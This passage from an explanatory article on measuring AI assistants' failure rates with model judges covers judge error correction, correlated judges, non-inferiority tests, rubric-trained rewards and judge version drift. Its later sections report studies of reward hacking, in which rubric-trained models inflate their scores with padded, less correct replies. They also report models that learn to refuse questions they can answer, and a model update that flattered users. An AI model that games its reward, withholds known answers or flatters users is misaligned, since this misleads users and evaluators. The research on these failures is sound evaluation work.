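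A judged rate of 11.5% corresponds to a true rate of (0.115 − 0.05)/0.85, or 7.6%. An assistant with that true rate has roughly an even chance of passing, so a supplier who wants to pass reliably needs a lower true rate. The worked case, with 600 failures out of 5,000 (12%), would not pass.

The 400 labels alone would require a measured rate below 7.5%. The judge's 5,000 verdicts have therefore moved the cutoff by a tenth of a point, about as much as 26 more human labels would have. The table compares other ways to improve the test:

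| Evidence | Equivalent cutoff on true failures |
|---|---|
| 400 human labels alone | 7.5% |
| 400 labels and 5,000 judged replies | 7.6% |
| 400 labels and 50,000 judged replies | 7.8% |
| 800 human labels alone | 8.3% |
| 400 labels and 5,000 judged replies, with f cut to 1% | 8.5% |
| 5,000 judged replies, with m and f known exactly | 9.1% |

Grading ten times as many replies hardly helps, because it doesn't make m or f any more certain. Cutting false fails from 5% to 1% makes the judge's verdicts worth about 740 more human labels. The best judge for estimating a rate may even miss more bad replies. With f at 1% and m at 30%, the cutoff would be 7.7%, slightly better than with the original judge. A judge with those error rates would be a poor filter, since it would let 30% of bad replies reach customers. Zhu's judge, which wrongly failed only 0.1% of the facts present, had an error profile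 suited to estimating a rate.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on toxic comments, hate speech and harmful replies. It kept the risk of a wrong pass near 5% and beat human labels alone when the judge was good. Another method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still. It starts with the failure rate according to the judge and adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts on the labeled outputs. This uses the labels as direct evidence about the failure rate, whereas Feng and colleagues' method uses them only to measure the judge. However, Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the labeled sample has a different share of bad outputs from the rest.

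Feng and colleagues warn that their normal approximation can be unreliable when failures are rare or there are very few labels. If 1% of replies are bad, 400 labeled replies will include about four bad ones, far too few to estimate m. A team should also choose its judge using a separate set of labels. Otherwise it may pick a judge that did well on those 400 replies by chance, and m and f will look lower than they are. The method also assumes the human labels are correct, which is doubtful for replies that reasonable people could disagree about.

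### Adding more judges

Having several judges vote can reduce mistakes, but only if the judges don't all make the same ones. Suppose three judges each pass 10% of bad replies. A majority vote will pass only 2.8% if their mistakes are independent, but still 10% if all three make the same mistakes.

Model judges are often closer to the second case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and the majority label counted as correct. Kohli measured the average correlation between the models' errors, c, and used a standard formula for how many independent votes k judges are worth:

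k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the panel scored 6.5 and 2.5 points below its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in about 9% of cases. The panel beat the average judge, which scored 67.5%, so voting makes sense for a team that doesn't know which judge is best, though a team with 400 human labels can find out.

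Judges built in different ways can share errors too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, September 2026) compared three inexpensive language models with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no explanation. On Jev's 12 most confident wrong answers from each of seven data sets, 84 in all, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. The median verdict of several judges was never significantly better than the verdict of the best single judge.

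Some of those shared "errors" may be cases where the human label was questionable, since the raters had disagreed about many of them. Either way, the shop has to measure a panel's m and f by comparing the panel's combined verdicts with human labels, as it would for a single judge, rather than by multiplying the members' error rates.

### What an overall rate hides

Serious failures need their own, much lower limit. Suppose the shop allows at most one reply in 1,000 to reveal another customer's address. If nobody finds such a failure in 2,995 replies, the 95% upper bound is just below that limit. But an assistant that fails at half the permitted rate would have only a 22% chance of producing that many replies without a failure. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives a formula for the number of tests needed to estimate a small failure rate within a chosen margin.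 Under this formula, distinguishing one failure in 2,000 from one in 1,000 requires about 7,700 random cases.

Random testing is impractical for much rarer failures. *Bounding the Black Box* cites the aviation industry's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours. Showing that an assistant fails no more than once in a billion replies would take about three billion replies without a failure. For failures this rare, a developer has to rely on other safeguards, such as software that prevents the assistant from seeing other customers' addresses.

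A judge can help find rare failures if people check what it flags. With f at 1%, it would flag about 50 harmless replies in 5,000, which a person could read in an hour or two. If none of the flagged replies contains a real leak, and the judge misses 10% of leaks, the upper bound on the leak rate is about 3/(5,000 × 0.9), or 0.07%. The shop would have to measure the miss rate by planting leaks in test replies, since real leaks are too scarce.

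An overall rate can also hide poor results for one group, such as the shop's older customers. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) recommends routinely breaking down the rate of acceptable responses by group. Each group then needs a large enough sample. If 5% of complaints are in Spanish, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20, and even if all 20 replies were good, the upper bound on the rate of bad replies in Spanish would be 14%. The shop should sample each language separately, then weight the results by each language's share of complaints to calculate the overall rate.

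Requiring every group to pass, like requiring every criterion to pass, makes a good system more likely to fail by chance. Larger samples per group would reduce this risk. The shop also needs to measure m and f in each language, because a judge that recognizes a rude reply in English may miss one in Spanish.

Frequent users see more of a system's failures. If 7% of replies are bad and failures are independent, 58% of customers who write 12 times a year will get at least one bad reply that year. If failures cluster, fewer customers will get a bad reply, but those who do will get more of them. The shop should therefore also measure the share of customers who get at least one bad reply and the share who get more than one.

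Kohli's formula also applies when the same case is tested repeatedly. Suppose the shop runs 500 complaints through the assistant ten times each, producing 5,000 replies. A complaint that causes trouble once will probably cause trouble again. If the correlation between replies to the same complaint is 0.5, ten replies are worth 1.8 independent ones, so the 5,000 are worth about 900. Using 5,000 in the formula for the confidence bound would make the result look much more certain than it is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend explicit statistical models that show how much each cause contributes to the variation and how difficult each test question is.

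### No worse than the present system

The shop may already have an assistant and want to know whether to replace it. Under a fixed limit of 10%, a new version that fails 8% of the time could pass even if the present one fails only 2% of the time. The shop could instead use a *non-inferiority test*, as drug trials do. The new version passes if the upper confidence bound on the increase in failure rate is below a margin chosen in advance.

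Suppose the margin is two percentage points. The shop tests each version on 2,000 different complaints, and people grade the replies. The current version fails 160 times, or 8%, and the new one 180 times, or 9%. The difference is one point, but its upper bound is about 2.5 points, which exceeds the margin, so the new version doesn't pass.

The test is more sensitive if both versions answer the same 2,000 complaints. Suppose both fail on 120, the present version alone fails on another 40, and the new one alone fails on another 60. The failure rates are still 8% and 9%, but the 120 shared failures no longer add to the uncertainty. The standard error of the difference is about √(40 + 60)/2,000, or 0.5 points, and the upper bound falls to 1.8 points, so the new version now passes.

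Finding "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence. If the old version failed on four of 50 complaints and the new version failed on seven of 50, the difference would not be statistically significant, but the new version's true failure rate could plausibly be 16 points higher. A team that relied on significance alone could get almost any version approved by testing it on very few complaints.

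A model judge has one advantage in a comparison. If it has the same m and f for both versions, f cancels out:

judged difference = (1 − m − f) × true difference.

With m at 10% and f at 5%, a true difference of two points appears as 1.7. If the judge had produced the counts in the paired test, the new version would have failed, because the upper bound of 1.8 is above 1.7. The advantage disappears if the judge is more likely to pass one version's bad outputs, for instance because that version writes more confidently.

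The margin should depend on how much more harm the shop would accept and on the current failure rate. Two more failures per 100 replies may be tolerable when the current rate is 20%, but would triple a rate of 1%. Rao and Callison-Burch counted two judges as equivalent if the 90% interval for the difference in their accuracy lay within five points of zero. They acknowledge that they chose this margin after seeing the data and that it is lenient where accuracy is low. On one set of student essays, Jev matched the human grade 13.4% of the time, so five points was more than a third of its score.

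A non-inferiority test can preserve a bad standard. If the present assistant fails 30% of the time, a new version that fails 31% of the time can pass. And if the shop compares each release only with the last, small losses can add up. The shop can prevent both problems by combining the tests. Each new version would have to show a failure rate that is below 10% and no more than two percentage points above that of a fixed reference version, run on the same new complaints.

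## What happens when models are trained on the criterion and standards move

Comparing every new version with the same reference version works only if a score keeps its meaning. A score can lose its meaning if a developer trains the model on the criteria that later decide whether it passes, or if the standards of the human and model judges change.

### From criterion to reward

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces how rubrics went from grading finished outputs to training the models that write them. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training method, which uses the same scoring formula as the fever rubric. A judge scores several replies to the same question, often eight, and software subtracts the group's average from each score. Training then makes above-average replies more likely and below-average ones less likely.

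A reply that scores 0.72 in a group averaging 0.50 gets +0.22. Every word in it shares that credit, including any bad advice.

Suppose the developer rewards only replies that score at least 0.6. A reply that scores 0.55 then gets the same reward as one that scores 0.10, and a 0.95 gets the same reward as a 0.60. If all eight replies to a question fall on the same side of the mark, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing from them. For a model that passes 5% of the time, this happens on about 66% of questions (0.95⁸).

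A graded score produces fewer ties, which may be why 0 to 10 ratings trained better models than yes-or-no verdicts in most of the comparisons described earlier. But it also rewards small gains on whatever is easiest to improve. A reminder to give the baby fluids may raise the score as much as a sounder judgment about whether the baby needs a hospital, and the reminder is much easier to write. Replies can also reach the top of a graded scale. At one point in a training run described in *OPD Before RL* (2026), all eight replies got full marks on 41.2% of questions.

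### What a strict cut teaches

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied what a model learns from a grader's pass-fail cutoff. In 814 training runs, they trained two small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5. Answering therefore had the higher expected score only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer.

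At the default cut, a judge accepts any answer it rates as more likely right than wrong. Four judges accepted 62 to 87% of the untrained models' answers, including 18 to 55% of the wrong ones. Models trained with these judges at this cut seldom learned to abstain. After training with one of the judges, Llama 3.1 8B gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with an answer key.

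A stricter cut reduces the wrong answers at a price. If a judge accepts a share A of the answers and a share ρ of them is right, it must reject at least

max(0, 1 − A/ρ)

of the right ones, however much it knows. For example, if 80 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts only 40, at least 40 right answers must go, which is half of them. In the experiment, 83% of Llama's answers were right. At the strictest cut the judges accepted 35 to 37%, so they had to reject at least 56 to 58% of the right answers. They actually rejected 56 to 59%. The cut alone explains nearly all of these false fails, and the judges' doubts mainly decided which right answers were lost.

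Those doubts were especially common for questions about the capitals of former states. One judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the right capital of the Roman Republic, but its strictest cutoff accepted only answers above 98%. Llama's 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states that it answered correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously named correctly, none of which had appeared in training. It still named nearly all the capitals of present-day countries. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama got 94% of the refused capitals right, so it had not lost the ability to name them.

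To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance copied another judge's strict verdicts and changed by hand only those on the twelve answers. Llama refused to answer 31% of the questions about capitals of former states when the grader rejected none of the twelve, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all of them.

Wrong answers that the judge rewarded spread much less. The model memorized them for the particular question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. False fails concentrated on one kind of question can therefore do more lasting harm in training than scattered false passes.

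The damage did not show in the overall figures. Models trained by strict judges withheld known answers on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. Taking a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Grading against an answer key could also do harm. On one set of questions, exact matching rejected 37 to 39% of right answers, and in four of six runs the other model, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up answering "I don't know" to every question.

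Yue and Vance tested a remedy that uses no judge. The untrained model answers each question 32 times, and if at least 20 answers agree, training rewards that answer. Otherwise it rewards "I don't know". On average, the results were within 0.2 points out of 100 of those from using the answer key, and the models refused only 9 to 11% of the questions about former-state capitals. The method did worse when a model was confidently wrong, so choosing how many answers must agree still requires a labeled sample.

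The models were small and gave answers of a few words, and Yue and Vance did not establish whether the same thing happens with longer writing. In any case, it takes little effort to follow their advice and count the judge's rejections of good outputs by type before training. If a hospital's judge fails most good summaries of trials in children, the hospital should find out why before it uses that judge as a reward.

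### Higher scores, worse answers

Two experiments in 2026 trained models on medical rubrics and then asked whether the answers had improved by any other standard.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum of its rubric criteria. The model's coverage, its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on a separate set of criteria from HealthBench's physicians, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. To meet these criteria, a reply must get the main decision right for the user, for instance by stating clearly that the patient needs emergency care. The model's replies also became four times as long. In response to "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

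A model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave both scores, so its biases might have affected them. But when it compared replies without seeing a rubric, it preferred the untrained model's replies 66% of the time, and a judge from another company preferred them 94% of the time. The same judges preferred the trained model for creative and other writing, so the decline is not inevitable.

The reward favored mentioning more items even before training began. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an extra relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it. Any team can run this check on its own rubric in an afternoon.

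They then changed how the criteria turned into a reward:

| Reward | Physicians' criteria | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria in a few groups, each all or nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
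| Rewritten criteria in a single all-or-nothing group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Shorter replies barely helped. Grouping the criteria did help, because a reply that names one easy item now gets no credit unless it also meets the group's other criteria. Putting all the criteria in one group amounts to a single pass-fail cutoff, and about two thirds of the sets of eight replies then tied. Partial credit for each group worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so the gain came from no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

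None of these rewards restored the model's original score on the physicians' criteria. Training it to imitate example replies, with no rubric reward, raised the score to 66.3, but its medical exam score fell by 5.7 points.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the judge's mistakes from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either a weak or a strong judge and had three leading models check the results. With the weak judge on medical questions, the three unanimously rejected 39% of newly credited criteria early in training and 65% later. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. In over a third of all wrong credits, the criterion had several requirements and the reply met only some of them. This is another reason to give each criterion a single claim.

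The better judge did not solve the problem. With the rubric, the three models preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of medical questions, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that rewarded replies for containing something, and only 9% was on criteria that checked whether statements were true or penalized unwanted content.

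Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the problem to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to adding up scores across criteria. Both explanations can be right. Regrouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss, so the way scores are added up matters, but most of the loss remained.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities decline while the total score rises. Their remedy is to compare replies on each quality separately. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead leaves out criteria at random during training. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge from another model family also grades the same replies, and a growing gap between the two judges' scores is a warning to stop training.

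For a pass-fail decision, it is safest to keep some criteria and at least one judge out of training. A supplier that trained its model on the hospital's rubric can honestly report a high score on it, but the hospital learns more from criteria the supplier has never seen and from asking a few doctors which of two summaries they would rather receive. OpenAI's 2025 update that made its model flatter users had also done well on the measures the company was watching.

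### Criteria, users and judges change too

Standards also move when no model is being trained. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine practitioners wrote checks for a model that extracted names from tweets. Five wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't foreseen, and the same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to require only that most were. The paper calls this *criteria drift*. Grading requires criteria, but people also need to grade some outputs to discover what their criteria are. Newer work such as *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) still starts from this problem.

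Users' expectations rise as systems improve. When listeners rated computer voices from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones, the old voices scored one point lower out of five than they had originally. Part of the drop comes from hearing the old voices next to better ones. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) found that when a test included only good systems, the weakest of them lost the most points. Customers make similar comparisons when another company's assistant gives them a better reply. Systems' rankings change less than their scores. In *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?* (2021), new ratings of old systems correlated strongly with the original ones.

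A new model judge can change the scores suddenly. Suppose the hospital's summaries average 80, their measured scores have a standard deviation of 9, and the pass mark is 70, so about 13% fail. If a new version of the judge scores them three points lower, about 22% of the same summaries will fail.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, show that such a change is not always a simple shift. They had old and new versions of three judges score the same research proposals:

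- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6** became more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, mostly across the board.
- **Gemma 3 to 4** became harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones, so no single correction would fit.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2** gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each. Of the proposals in the old version's top 30%, 59% dropped out.

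A newer judge is therefore not always harsher or better. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) likewise found that only one of the judge upgrades they tested, from a very small model to a slightly larger one, clearly improved accuracy.

### A maintenance routine

The best protection is a set of *anchors*, fixed outputs that people have already graded. If the judge's grades for them change, the judge must have changed. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested this with 200 anchors, having the judge rescore one for every five new outputs. The method detected a real version change in all 60 simulated runs on assistant replies and in 50 of 60 on summaries, typically after about 500 new outputs. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it detected only 7% of the changes. In another test with the smaller set, a harsher judge usually made it look as if the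 product had got worse. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every output was no substitute, since it raised a false alarm in 75% of runs on assistant replies in which nothing had changed.

The hospital's routine might be:

1. **Keep anchors.** Store about 200 summaries with their source texts and the doctors' grades. Include ordinary summaries as well as many near the pass mark.
2. **Rescore them regularly.** Fix the judge's version and instructions, and have it grade some anchors every day in case the supplier changes the model without notice.
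3. **Compare judges before switching.** Run the old judge twice and the new one once on the anchors. If the new judge gives most summaries the same score, don't use it. If it ranks them differently by more than the old judge differs from itself, regrade everything that still matters. If only the level has moved, adjust the scores.
4. **Get fresh human grades.** Every three months, have doctors grade 100 recent summaries, mixed with 50 anchors that they don't know are old.
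5. **Write down every change of limit.** Record the old and new limits, the reason, the evidence, who decided, and which recent verdicts would have been different.

Step 3 follows the method Zhang and Yang propose, which needs only about 200 calls to the judge. They settled its thresholds after seeing much of their data. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, 12.5% of pass-fail verdicts changed on the anchors, but 33% changed on the wider set of proposals. Adjusting the scores cut the 33% to 19%, so the hospital should still regrade summaries near the pass mark.

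Step 4 is necessary because several model judges can agree with one another while drifting away from people, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns. It also helps to identify what has moved:

| What moved | Judge's grades for the anchors | Doctors' new grades for the anchors | Doctors' grades for recent summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | Change | Same | Same |
| The doctors' standard | Same | Change | Change |
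| The summarizer | Same | Same | Change |

If the doctors' standard has changed, the hospital should regrade the anchors but keep the old grades, so that it can still tell whether this year's summaries would have passed last year.

### Learning, or lowering the bar

The acceptance limit can change without changing the standard. If a new judge scores every summary three points lower than the old one did, lowering the acceptance limit by three points keeps the tolerance limit the same. Keeping the old acceptance limit would unintentionally raise the standard.

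Changes to the criteria are harder to judge. Suppose the list of ten key facts includes the trial's registration number, which a new model usually omits. The hospital asks its readers, finds that none of them has ever used the number, and removes it from the list. The hospital has learned something about what patients need. If the model usually omitted the age limit and the hospital removed that instead, it would be lowering its standard. Both changes raise the pass rate, and someone could plausibly justify either.

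A good reason to change a criterion concerns the people who use the output, or what happens to them, and would be just as good if the change made the model fail. The practitioners who relaxed "all proper nouns" to "most" may have realized that a few words that weren't proper nouns did no harm, or they may have grown used to what the model produced. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises this doubt about its own participants, who added criteria on formatting and readability after seeing outputs. Showing another group outputs from a different model is one way to find out. If that group asks for the same change, it probably isn't just a reaction to one model's outputs.

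Refusing to change a criterion can also be a mistake. One practitioner in the 2024 experiment twice gave an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades. Correcting the criterion and regrading the earlier outputs is better, as teachers do when they find a flaw in a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays.

The shop's test of 100 replies put the upper bound on the failure rate at 12.7%, above the limit of 10%. If the shop raises the limit to 13% after seeing this result, the assistant passes, but the promised 5% risk of passing a bad system no longer holds, because the shop might have chosen 15% if the bound had been 14%. A change prompted by one set of results should take effect only with a fresh sample, and it should apply to the reference version too. Preferably, the person who approves the change should not know which systems it would help.

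Sometimes a shop has good reason to use a system that fails, for example because the old one is about to shut down. It can approve an exception with an end date without changing the limit. The record will show that the assistant failed at 10%, and the next version will still have to meet the limit.
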